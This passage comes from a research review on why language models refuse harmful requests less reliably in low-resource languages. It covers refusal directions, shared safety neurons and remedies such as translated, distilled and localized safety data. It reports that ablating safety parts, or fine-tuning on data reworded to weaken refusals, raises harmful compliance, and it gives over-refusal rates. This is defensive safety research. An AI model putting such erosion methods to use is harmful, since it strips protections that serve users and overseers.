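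Languages and models can't be the whole explanation, because Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a clear signal in Swahili and Amharic using the same Llama and Qwen models as Oppong and colleagues. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages on it. They calculated the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including those where the models rarely refused, such as Amharic, in which Qwen2.5 7B refused only 4% of harmful requests.

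Some of this is compatible with Oppong and colleagues' results, because a signal that retains 5% of its English strength can still separate harmful from harmless requests if the scores within each group vary little. The negative values are harder to reconcile. For Qwen in Amharic, harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones in one study and higher in the other, at neighbouring layers. The most likely cause of this difference is the harmless text, which Aziz and colleagues took from the same translated dataset in every language, although their use of an averaged direction may also have contributed.

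Their results resemble the imaginary Swahili model with the cut-off at 4. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but all the scores had shifted, so fewer harmful requests reached the range where the models refuse. Across the three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones.

Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier that adds the direction to requests it flags as harmful and removes it from the rest. When they set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language, refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Without target-language examples, the classifier made Llama worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer. So a shifted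 threshold explains much of the gap, but not all of it. In about two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had flagged the request as harmful and added the direction, but the model still answered.

Those failures suggest a second weak point, after the model has recognised the harm. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found one in Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks (experts). They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the directions for harm were nearly the same in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine of about 0.9. The later change that produced a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction. The overlap between English and the other languages in the experts most associated with harm also fell, from 0.43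 in the middle layers to 0.03 at the end, where 1 means identical sets.

On this account, a model's recognition of harm is shared across languages, but some of the mechanisms that turn it into a refusal are not. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm direction while the model was writing, it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. They studied one model closely, and a second showed the same drop in shared experts. *Minionese* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "upstream" failures, in which the harm signal is too weak, and "downstream" ones, in which the model represents the harm but suppresses the refusal.

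The papers therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The English direction can influence refusals in many languages, even some poorly protected ones. But a shared direction doesn't guarantee that a harmful request will score high enough along it, or that the model will refuse a request that does. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. Aziz and colleagues cite several works that find more than one, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026).

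### Shared safety neurons and pathways

Two other studies looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals in more than one language. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as one row or column of the weight matrices in a model's attention layers, which combine information from different words. They switched off each neuron and measured how much the output changed, using 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with answers in each language. A safety neuron ranks in the top 3% of its layer by this measure for the harmful set but not for the ordinary one. Fewer than 0.3% of neurons are shared safety neurons, which meet this test in both English and another language.

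*Who Bridges Safety?* identifies connections between safety neurons instead. It starts with safety neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's hidden state separately. It links two of these neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first alters the second more than random changes do. Links that appear in both English and another language form the shared safety pathways.

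Both studies then disabled the shared parts, and for comparison the same number of random ones. These are average harmful compliance rates on MultiJail outside English:

| Model | Parts | Nothing disabled | Random parts disabled | Shared parts disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Neurons | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pathways | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% |
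| Qwen3 8B | Pathways | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

In every case, compliance rose more when the shared parts were disabled than in the random comparison, so these parts do contribute to refusals in several languages, though how much varies. In Llama, disabling shared neurons raised compliance only four points above the random comparison. Disabling all of each language's safety neurons, shared or not, raised Llama's average rate by 36 points. Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable, but given this difference, much of the protection appears to lie outside the shared set.

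They next trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the model's weights, on English safety examples and their translations. *Who Bridges Safety?* did the same with the English safety pathways. Both studies also tried English examples alone, which matters most for a provider whose safety data are in English. The table gives average compliance on MultiJail, though the two studies averaged over somewhat different languages.

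| Model | Parts trained | Before | English examples only | English and translated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Neurons | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Pathways | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Pathways | 15.2% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

Adding translations helped every time, while English examples alone helped in two cases out of five. The translated set was also larger, so language may not explain the entire difference. English-only training made Gemma much worse in one study and much better in the other, so the outcome can't depend only on the model. The same training may have had no effect on Qwen or done some harm. The starting point of 15.2% is uncertain because another table in *Who Bridges Safety?* gives the original model's rate as 28.1% over a slightly wider set of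 languages.

Which neurons were trained also mattered. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons on the full multilingual set, compliance fell less, to 5.1% in Gemma and 13.1% in Llama, and it hardly changed in Qwen. They also report that ordinary LoRA training on this set raised Gemma's compliance to 33.1%. But in their table, Llama's LoRA results are identical to Gemma's on both tests, so at least one model's results are probably an error. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, LoRA reduced Gemma's rate to 2.5%, the same as pathway training, with a learning rate a quarter as high.

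The multilingual training also protected languages it didn't include. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues left Bengali out, Llama's compliance in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one test and from 73% to 15% on another. Pathway training left over-refusal about the same or lower in Gemma and Llama, but in Qwen refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose from 1.6% to 5.6%.

*Who Bridges Safety?* also gives a mathematical reason why shared parts aren't enough. Let $g_{\text{en}}$ and $g_{\text{sw}}$ be the gradients of the English and Swahili safety losses on the shared pathways. A gradient shows how changing each weight would change the loss. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the Swahili safety loss changes by approximately

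$$\Delta L_{\text{sw}} \approx -\eta\left(g_{\text{en}} \cdot g_{\text{sw}} + \alpha \lVert g_{\text{sw}} \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on Swahili safety examples. The second term always reduces the loss. With English examples alone, $\alpha$ is zero and everything depends on whether the two gradients agree. Two languages can use the same pathways and still need different changes to them. The researchers measured a related quantity, the agreement between the languages' safety activations on the shared pathways. It was positive for every language they tested, but generally weaker for those with less training text, such as Nepali.

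### What this predicts for a non-English fine-tune

None of these experiments mixed safety examples into a customer's data, so their predictions for that case are inferences. The gradient formula extends to it easily. With a mixing share of $\rho$ and only English safety examples,

$$\Delta L_{\text{sw}} \approx -\eta\left[(1-\rho)\, g_{\text{customer}} \cdot g_{\text{sw}} + \rho\, g_{\text{en}} \cdot g_{\text{sw}}\right]$$

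where the gradients now cover all the weights that the job trains. If the customer's data weaken Swahili refusals, the first product is negative. English examples can offset the damage only if the second product is positive and large enough to make up for their small share. If it is close to zero, more English examples help only by taking the place of customer data.

If refusal depends on a shared direction, English examples should work best where the model already refuses reliably but fine-tuning could undo that. Shin and Hwang's Korean result fits this well, but they compared only compliance rates, so it can't confirm that the refusal direction was responsible. Nor could a provider tell whether a model had kept its protection by checking the direction alone, because Hawkins and colleagues found that how far it drifted after harmless fine-tuning didn't reliably track the loss of refusals.

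Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that when harmful Swahili requests score too low, English examples might preserve the existing direction without raising those scores. A few dozen Swahili examples might help more than hundreds of extra English ones. However, they tested this only with a classifier that acts while the model runs, and fine-tuning on the same 32 pairs could have a much smaller effect.

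If the last step towards a refusal is specific to each language, as in Sarvam-30B, English examples should mainly strengthen refusals that the model writes in English. That would support the idea that Krasnodębska and colleagues' 8B Llama looked safer than the 70B model in Slovak because it had mostly stopped answering in Slovak, though they didn't examine either model's activations.

The predictions differ most for Amharic. Oppong and colleagues' measurements imply that English safety examples would do almost nothing in Amharic, because harmful Amharic requests barely activate the English direction. Aziz and colleagues found that these requests do activate it, so English examples could help. Their evidence is stronger on this point, because they compared matched harmful and harmless requests and showed that adding the direction changes the models' behavior. But even with the direction added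 and Amharic examples used to set the threshold, Llama and Qwen each refused only about 32% of harmful Amharic requests, so English examples alone would probably leave most of the gap.

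## Whether translated, localized or model-generated safety data closes the gap

If English safety examples leave Swahili or Amharic poorly protected, the obvious remedy is to make examples in those languages. Translating an English safety example changes only its language, while localizing it also changes its content. If an English example about tax fraud mentions the IRS, the US tax agency, a Swahili translation would too, but a localized version could name Kenya's tax authority and refer to Kenyan law. Developers can also have a language model write safe answers or guide the training directly. These approaches overlap, because most developers now use models to translate and localize as well.

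Translated, localized or model-generated safety data can reduce a model's compliance with harmful requests in every language and still leave it less safe in some languages than in others. Comparing these kinds of data fairly therefore requires measuring the remaining gap with English, along with any increase in over-refusal or loss of general ability.

### Translating the examples

Deng and colleagues tried translation in 2023, when they published MultiJail. To avoid paying human annotators, they had ChatGPT expand some English seed examples into 50 pairs, 15 with harmful requests and 35 with ordinary ones, and translate them into MultiJail's nine other languages. After they fine-tuned ChatGPT on all 500 pairs for three epochs, its average rate of harmful compliance outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. That is a large effect for 150 safety examples, but it doesn't separate the benefit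 of translation from the benefit of adding safety examples in any language.

Deng and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the model became safer, but its accuracy on two multilingual reasoning tests fell. They suspected that the short refusals contributed to the drop, and suggested using answers that explain in more detail why a request is unsafe.

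Later experiments found much worse side effects in some models. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) translated 50 harmful English requests and their refusals to make 500 examples in ten languages. After training on them, Llama 3 8B complied with 1.1% of MultiJail's requests instead of 10.9%. In low-resource languages the rate fell from 25.1% to 2.0%, which nearly closed the gap with high-resource ones. But the model's accuracy on MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam, fell from 47.0% to 25.2%, about what guessing would score on its four-option questions.

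Adding general instruction data to the mix lowered accuracy further, to 10.1%. That is far below chance, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. A 7B chat model from DeepSeek lost little accuracy on the same exam with either mix, so the damage depends on the model.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, saw a similar loss of ability when they trained Llama 3 8B on GPT-4o's safe answers to XSafety requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The model's failure rate on MultiJail, which counts both harmful and garbled answers, fell from 21.2% to 8.5%, but its MMMLU accuracy fell from 48.2% to 17.7%. Qwen3 8B lost less accuracy, dropping from 64.7% to 59.2%, but its failure rate also fell less, from 21.7% to 17.1%.

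Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating these answers at $650, or $1,200 for the pairs of good and bad answers that preference methods such as DPO need. A company that sells fine-tuning could easily afford either. The loss of general ability and the need to check translations are more serious problems. Native speakers are expensive, and poor translations can spoil the training data, as happened with the Irish examples in Hawkins and colleagues' study.

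How well a remedy appears to work also depends on the test. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that Qwen3 8B, after training on high-resource languages alone, complied with 5.9% of requests in one translated test but 23.4% of those in MultiJail. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a finding that naively translated training data reduced performance, which they take as support for building localized data instead.

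### Translating the reasoning as well

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer who translates safety examples for them has to decide whether to translate the reasoning too. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (Al Sahili, 2026) tested this in a small five-week project for BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses. The project used one model with 1.5 billion parameters that reasons in the user's language, and about 1,000 English safety examples with written reasoning. GPT-4o mini translated the examples into Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The table shows the share of answers that an automated judge rated safe, averaged over English and those four languages.

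| Training data | StrongREJECT test | JBB test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English examples | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Most of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the requests, although Al Sahili concludes that translating the reasoning matters. Translating the reasoning added only two points on one test and one point on the other. That gain could easily be luck, given how much small models varied between random seeds in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. The version with translated reasoning often did better than the English-only version even on English requests, but results in Hindi were less consistent. The project measured only safety, so a version's scores would not have fallen if it refused more harmless requests.

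### Using English requests to teach refusals in other languages

Zhang, Guo and colleagues proposed a method that avoids translating the requests. They had first tested whether the language of the request or of the answer was the weak point, by telling models which language to answer in. They compared only requests for which the model obeyed that instruction in every version. These are the harmful compliance rates for Llama 3 8B:

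| Request | Answer | All languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target language | Target language | 7.5% | 18.8% |
| English | Target language | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| Target language | English | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Switching the answer to English helped far more than switching the request to English. The model could evidently recognise many harmful requests in low-resource languages but was worse at refusing in those languages. This agrees with Kompella and Mahajan's finding that the last steps towards a refusal differ between languages.

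Their method, E-Proxy, therefore keeps each harmful request $x$ in English and puts an instruction such as "Please answer in Javanese" in front of it. It pairs this with a fixed refusal in that language, $y_L$:

$$\text{translated example} = \big(\text{translate}(x),\ \text{translate}(y)\big)$$

$$\text{E-Proxy example} = \big(\text{“Please answer in } L\text{”} + x,\ y_L\big)$$

A provider with English safety data needs only one refusal per language, so the examples take almost no work to make. The researchers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 50 English requests with refusals in ten languages. Llama's compliance rate on MultiJail fell from 10.9% to 0.2%, although the test requests were in the target languages and the training requests were in English. Its MMMLU accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.2%, a far smaller loss than with translated examples. The compliance rate of DeepSeek's model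 fell from 22.4% to 0.9%, and its MMMLU accuracy fell by one point.

These are some of the best MultiJail results for such a small training set, but Zhang, Guo and colleagues measured usefulness with multiple-choice exams. A model can do well on an exam and still refuse a harmless question about medicines because it sounds dangerous. A fixed refusal also gives users no explanation suited to their request. Instructing the original Llama to think and answer in English cut compliance to 3.1% without any training, but users may not be able to read the answers.

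### Learning from the model's own English answers

Qin and colleagues' own method, multilingual self-distillation, uses no written answers. Distillation normally trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here both start as copies of the same model. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The teacher can therefore use the model's stronger English safeguards, and training makes the student behave the same way without the extra information.

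At each step $t$ of an answer, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_L, y_{<t})\ \|\ p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_L, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

$x_L$ and $x_{\text{en}}$ are the two versions of the request, $c$ is the instruction to reason in English, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $T$ is the answer's length. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match. The weight $w_t$ is large where the teacher assigns a high probability to a next token and the student assigns it a low one, which often happens at the words that decide whether an answer is a refusal. The teacher's parameters stay fixed. Either the teacher or the student can generate the answer $y$, and the table shows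 the version that uses the student's answers.

The researchers trained on XSafety requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested ten languages.

| Model | MultiJail failures, before | After | MMMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 2.0% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7% | 10.0% | 64.7% | 66.8% |

Llama's failure rate in Swahili, which was not in the training data, fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen's remained at 67.6%, mainly because the model writes Swahili badly. In the version that used the teacher's answers, 57.1% of Qwen's Swahili answers were garbled and only 6.7% were harmful. That version cut Qwen's average failure rate in the other languages from about 13.5% to 3.9%. The method doesn't teach a model a new language, but it can teach the model to refuse in one it already writes tolerably well.

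The English version of the request and the instruction to reason in English both mattered. Giving the teacher only the English request left Llama with a 7.0% failure rate and cut its MMMLU accuracy to 30.3%. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal to copy was worse, with a 11.6% failure rate and 18.6% accuracy. Qin and colleagues infer that such a refusal teaches the model a shortcut instead of transferring its safeguards.

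The listed cost of response data is zero, but this excludes the cost of the translated requests, which XSafety's professional translators had already checked. The method also needs a model that refuses reliably in English, so a customer's fine-tuned model that had already lost its English refusals would be a poor source of response data.

### When a stronger model's answers made models less safe

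*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that fine-tuning three open models on a stronger model's unfiltered answers made none of them safer. The answers came from OpenAI's o1-mini, which complied with only 3.1% of MultiJail's requests. It answered about 28,000 XSafety requests in ten languages, and the open models were then fine-tuned on those answers with LoRA for two epochs.

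The researchers later repeated the training using only o1-mini's simple refusals. The table gives harmful compliance on MultiJail and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Measure | Before | All o1-mini answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Harmful compliance | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmful compliance | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
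| Qwen3 8B | Harmful compliance | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

The increases in Gemma and Qwen appeared across several random seeds, while Llama's was small enough to be chance. Larger models also worsened, with compliance rising by 8.4 points in Llama 2 13B, 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 in Qwen3 14B. Training all of Gemma 2 2B's weights instead of using LoRA gave nearly the same result, and lower learning rates didn't produce an overall improvement.

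Part of the change in Qwen came from its Swahili becoming more coherent. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were garbled. After training, that share was about ten percentage points lower, and the share of harmful answers had risen by about as much. Llama, by contrast, complied with harmful requests slightly less often in both Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data.

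The researchers propose three causes that may reinforce one another. First, many of o1-mini's answers carefully discussed sensitive history, responded to risky role-play or answered multiple-choice questions about safety, rather than simply refusing. Another model classed 33.1% of the answers as such "boundary" cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. Learning to engage with these requests may have made the students worse at distinguishing which ones to refuse. Second, the students may have copied and amplified the teacher's weaknesses. Third, narrow training may have made them forget earlier safety training and other skills.

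The repeat with simple refusals best supports the first explanation, because removing the other answers meant that training made Llama and Qwen safer instead of less safe. It also weakens the argument from forgetting. The researchers treat the lower mathematics scores as evidence of forgetting, but these scores stayed low after the repeat while compliance with harmful requests fell, so whatever lowered them was probably not the main threat to safety. Gemma still complied more than twice as often as before training, which the boundary answers can't explain.

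Qin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o's answers also suggests that the answers were the problem. They used XSafety requests too, but told GPT-4o to refuse unsafe requests politely and explain why, and their versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B became safer. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the number of languages and how garbled answers were counted, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does show that harmful requests from a respected safety dataset are not enough to make good safety examples.

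### Building localized data from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues built the largest localized set, MSafeTemp, and released it in October 2026. They wanted to localize harmful requests automatically, but well-protected models often refuse to translate them, so the team separated each request into an ordinary sentence and the few words that made it harmful.

The process begins with an English request. Google's Gemma 4 31B replaces the harmful words with labelled slots, such as one for a substance or an organisation, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B checks the resulting template. Gemma translates the text around the slots, the checker reviews the translation, and Gemma corrects any faulty parts. It also writes two paraphrases. Finally, it fills the slots in the target language in three ways:

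- Generic harmful terms produce translated requests.
- Harmless terms produce requests that look similar but deserve an answer, which helps to measure and prevent over-refusal.
- Names of real local groups, places, events or institutions produce localized requests.

The local names come from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists the names and the roles they can plausibly play in a request. Gemma wrote the cards and Google's Gemini checked them, but people reviewed only the few in languages the researchers knew. The checker accepted only 28% of the templates in the training collection as suitable for local names, so localized requests make up about 5% of the collection's 1.8 million prompts.

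That collection covers 44 languages and was built from 2,500 English requests. A separate test set covers 60 languages and was built from 200 requests in HarmBench, an English benchmark. Safety experts fluent in 11 languages rated samples of the prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.5 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals counted as over-refusals were probably reasonable.

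### What localized requests reveal

Five of seven leading open models complied less often with localized versions of the HarmBench requests than with translated ones, even though safety training seldom mentions local names. The largest drop was in the Swiss model Apertus 70B, from 13.1% to 5.9%. Compliance rose in two smaller models, from 10.1% to 12.4% in Apertus 8B and from 21.9% to 27.3% in Olmo 3 7B.

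Some of these differences came from rewording, because Gemma could rephrase a sentence to fit a local name. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore ran a second test in 12 languages in which only the names changed. Local names hardly changed how often the models complied. Apertus 8B complied with 11.2% of the generic versions and 13.1% of the localized ones, while Olmo 3.1 32B complied with 14.0% and 13.3%. This fits Oppong and colleagues' finding that literal and localized questions produced nearly the same internal directions.

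The names changed which requests the models answered. Only 40–45% of the harmful behaviours that occurred with either version occurred with both. Of the failures that occurred with just one version, about 45% occurred with the local names. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localized data expose failures that translation alone would miss.

That conclusion may be too strong, because swapping one generic term for another also changes the outcome. In a related test, checking only one set of terms per template missed roughly half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer. A better comparison would test whether local names reveal more new failures than a second set of generic terms. Localized tests are still worth having because a customer's users will mention local names, but the evidence doesn't show that those names are especially difficult for most models.

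### What training on MSafeTemp achieved

The researchers fine-tuned several open models on refusals, helpful answers to the harmless requests, and general instruction data. They then applied DPO to answers the models had written, preferring refusals for harmful requests and help for harmless ones. The table gives average rates on the 60-language test, with over-refusal measured on its harmless requests.

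| Model | Stage | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 63.6% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 67.1% | 83.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | After fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 60.6% | 75.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | After DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 62.3% | 76.2% |
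| Apertus 8B | Before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 61.6% | 63.3% |
| Apertus 8B | After fine-tuning | 3.0% | 13.4% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| Apertus 8B | After DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 61.7% | 51.4% |

DPO sharply narrowed the gap with English. Before DPO, Olmo complied with 1.3% of English requests, about 20 points below its average; afterwards, the difference was under three points. Languages outside the training set improved almost as much as those in it. Compliance with localized requests also fell, from 11.4% to 0.1% in Apertus and from 13.1% to 0.9% in Llama.

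The training had considerable side effects. Llama lost about 15 points in school mathematics and eight on MMLU, and Olmo refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests even after DPO. On OR-Bench, a separate over-refusal test, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although about 20% of that test's requests may be harmful. The researchers attribute some of the lost ability to aggressive fine-tuning and perhaps to the quality of the general data. They used at least 400,000 examples per model and 128 specialised processors, far more than a customer would typically use for fine-tuning.

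The safety results are most convincing on tests made in the same way as the training data. No test request came from an English original used in training, but the same model filled in the templates for both sets. Two outside tests left less room for improvement. Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 0.8% to 0.5% on a human-written multilingual set, while its score on a multilingual toxicity test worsened from 4.4% to 6.1%. Judge models from another family agreed only moderately with the original judge about which answers were harmful, but their ratings also showed that training reduced harmful compliance.

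These comparisons also don't separate the effect of the localized requests from that of the translated ones, which are far more numerous in the collection. A good translated set alone might have protected models against localized requests just as well.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows one result for each remedy. The rates are not directly comparable between rows because the tests, judges and treatment of garbled answers differ. In the self-distillation row, garbled answers count as failures.

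| Remedy | Source | Model | Harmful compliance | Effect on ability | Tested on localized requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated examples, 2023 | Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT | 10.2% → 4.0% | Fell as the safety share rose | No |
| Translated refusals | Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 1.1% | MMMLU 47.0% → 25.2% | No |
| Translated requests and reasoning | Al Sahili | 1.5B reasoning model | Safe answers 37.4% → 82.6% | Not measured | No |
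| E-Proxy | Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.2% | MMMLU 47.0% → 44.2% | No |
| Self-distillation | Qin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 21.2% → 2.0% | MMMLU unchanged | No |
| Unsorted o1-mini answers | *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation* | Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% → 21.6% | GSM8K 60.6% → 53.0% | No |
| MSafeTemp | Neuwinger and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Translated 15.8% → 1.9%, localized 13.1% → 0.9% | GSM8K 84.0% → 68.5% | Yes |

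E-Proxy and self-distillation have the best balance of safety and ability, and both nearly closed the gap for Llama 3 8B on translated tests. The evidence for self-distillation is stronger because it also worked on a second set of translated requests and in four models. Translated refusals also closed most of the gap, but Llama then did no better than guessing on a multilingual exam.

Only MSafeTemp has been shown to narrow the gap on both translated and localized requests. The other remedies might do so too, since localized requests were no harder than translated ones for most models. But MSafeTemp's localized requests all began as English ones. They test whether a model recognises a familiar harm with local names, and could miss a harm that has no English counterpart, such as a scam built around a local custom. Krasnodębska and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in RefusEU, whose model-written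 examples may not capture each country's linguistic and cultural nuances.

The safety training came last in all of these experiments. The researchers did not then fine-tune the protected model on a customer's data and test it again, so the results show how well each remedy can protect a model before a customer changes it. The effect of a few hundred E-Proxy examples may be no more durable than a developer's own safety training.

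Zhang, Guo and colleagues came closest to safety mixing in a run that combined translated safety examples with general instructions. Afterwards, Llama complied with only 2.7% of MultiJail's requests, but its multilingual exam score fell to 10.1%. DeepSeek's model complied with 3.4% and kept nearly all of its exam score. General instructions are also a poor substitute for a customer's Hindi banking data, which may weaken refusals in ways that a broad mix does not.

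## Safety examples that match the customer's task, and those that do not

Safety examples in the customer's own language can still fail to protect a fine-tuned model if they differ from the customer's data in format (multiple choice or free text), style (a list or a letter) or subject. For example, a bank might train a Hindi assistant on thousands of short account questions with one-line answers, mixed with Hindi safety examples that are chatty requests about violence. The model could keep refusing chatty harmful requests but answer a harmful request that looks like an account question.

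Researchers have tried two main remedies. In matching, they rewrite the safety examples to look like the customer's data. In gap-filling, they choose safety examples that the model currently gets wrong, whether or not these look like the customer's data. Nearly all experiments with either remedy used English safety examples and English tests.

### Rewriting safety examples in the customer's format

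Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, had a language model rewrite the safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues to match the format and style of samples from the customer's data. If the customer's data consisted of sentences to complete, for instance, a harmful request would become a sentence to complete, still paired with a safe answer. The researchers kept the subjects different from those in the customer's data because they wanted the fine-tuned model to go on distinguishing harmful requests from the customer's task.

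They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on datasets with definite right answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When safety examples made up half of the mix, the rewritten ones kept harmful compliance near 0% on one test and below the original model's 19% on another. Unmodified examples didn't do this consistently. In most cases, rewritten examples kept compliance on the first test below 5% even when they made up only 1% of the mix. In the hardest case, unmodified examples left it at 40% or more at every share up to 50%.

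The researchers measured these gains after training on data they had reworded to weaken refusals, as a malicious customer might. After training on the same data in its ordinary form, Llama 2 still complied with none of the harmful requests in the first test, so there was little damage to prevent. GPT-3.5 gave similar results. It complied with 0.2% of requests after training on one ordinary dataset and 56.0% after training on the most harmful reworded version. The latter rate fell to 23.9% with 10% unmodified safety examples and to zero with 10% rewritten ones.

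Eiras and colleagues concluded that honest customers are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident when they train it on such tasks. *DataRx* disputes this. Its researchers fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks and found that a higher learning rate usually improved accuracy on the task but weakened refusals much more than a lower rate did. Mistral 7B, which already complied with 65.5% of harmful requests on one test, became less safe even at the lower rate. The researchers suggest that the earlier study used well-protected models and cautious settings. If so, honest customers may need protection too, but the 2024 experiments don't show how much it would help them to match the safety examples to their task.

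Rewriting also has drawbacks. The model usually refused more harmless requests after training on rewritten examples than on unmodified ones. It still refused fewer than the original Llama 2, which refused 78% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A provider may also have to rewrite its entire safety set for every customer.

### Matching the style with 50 examples

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why the style of training examples matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that all asked for a list, or all asked for a poem. Compliance with harmful requests rose in every style they tested, and especially sharply when the requests matched the style of the training data. They infer that the model learns to associate that style with harmless intent. Replacing half of the training instructions with versions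 that had no set style reduced the effect considerably.

Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds a small number of safety examples written in the customer's style. They first tested it by adding 50 safety examples to 10,000 list-style or poem-style instructions, a share of about 0.5%. Examples in assorted styles helped the list-trained model, but only examples in the matching style fully preserved the original model's safety in both the list-trained and poem-trained models. Adding more matching examples further reduced compliance with harmful requests, but the model learned the customer's style somewhat less well.

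They then compared several remedies on three models. The table shows the percentage-point change in Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate after fine-tuning on 10,000 instructions in one style. The harmful test requests were in the same style.

| Safety examples | List | Poem | News story | Legal document | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +36.0 |
| Unmodified | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | −1.7 |
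| Rewritten to mimic the customer's data | −2.2 | +22.4 | +7.3 | +8.6 | −2.4 |
| Matching style (SafeStyle) | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 | −8.4 |

Most of the protection came from having any safety examples at all. For legal documents, unmodified examples prevented 47 of the 57 points of damage, and matching the style prevented the other 10. For poems, however, unmodified examples left the model much less safe than before.

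The third row weakens the general case for matching. The method there, proposed by Eiras and colleagues, did about as well as leaving the examples unchanged. One likely reason is that SafeStyle inserts the exact kind of phrase that marks the customer's style, such as "Write a poem to", whereas a general rewrite may imitate the customer's data without reproducing that phrase. How the examples are matched may therefore matter more than the decision to match them.

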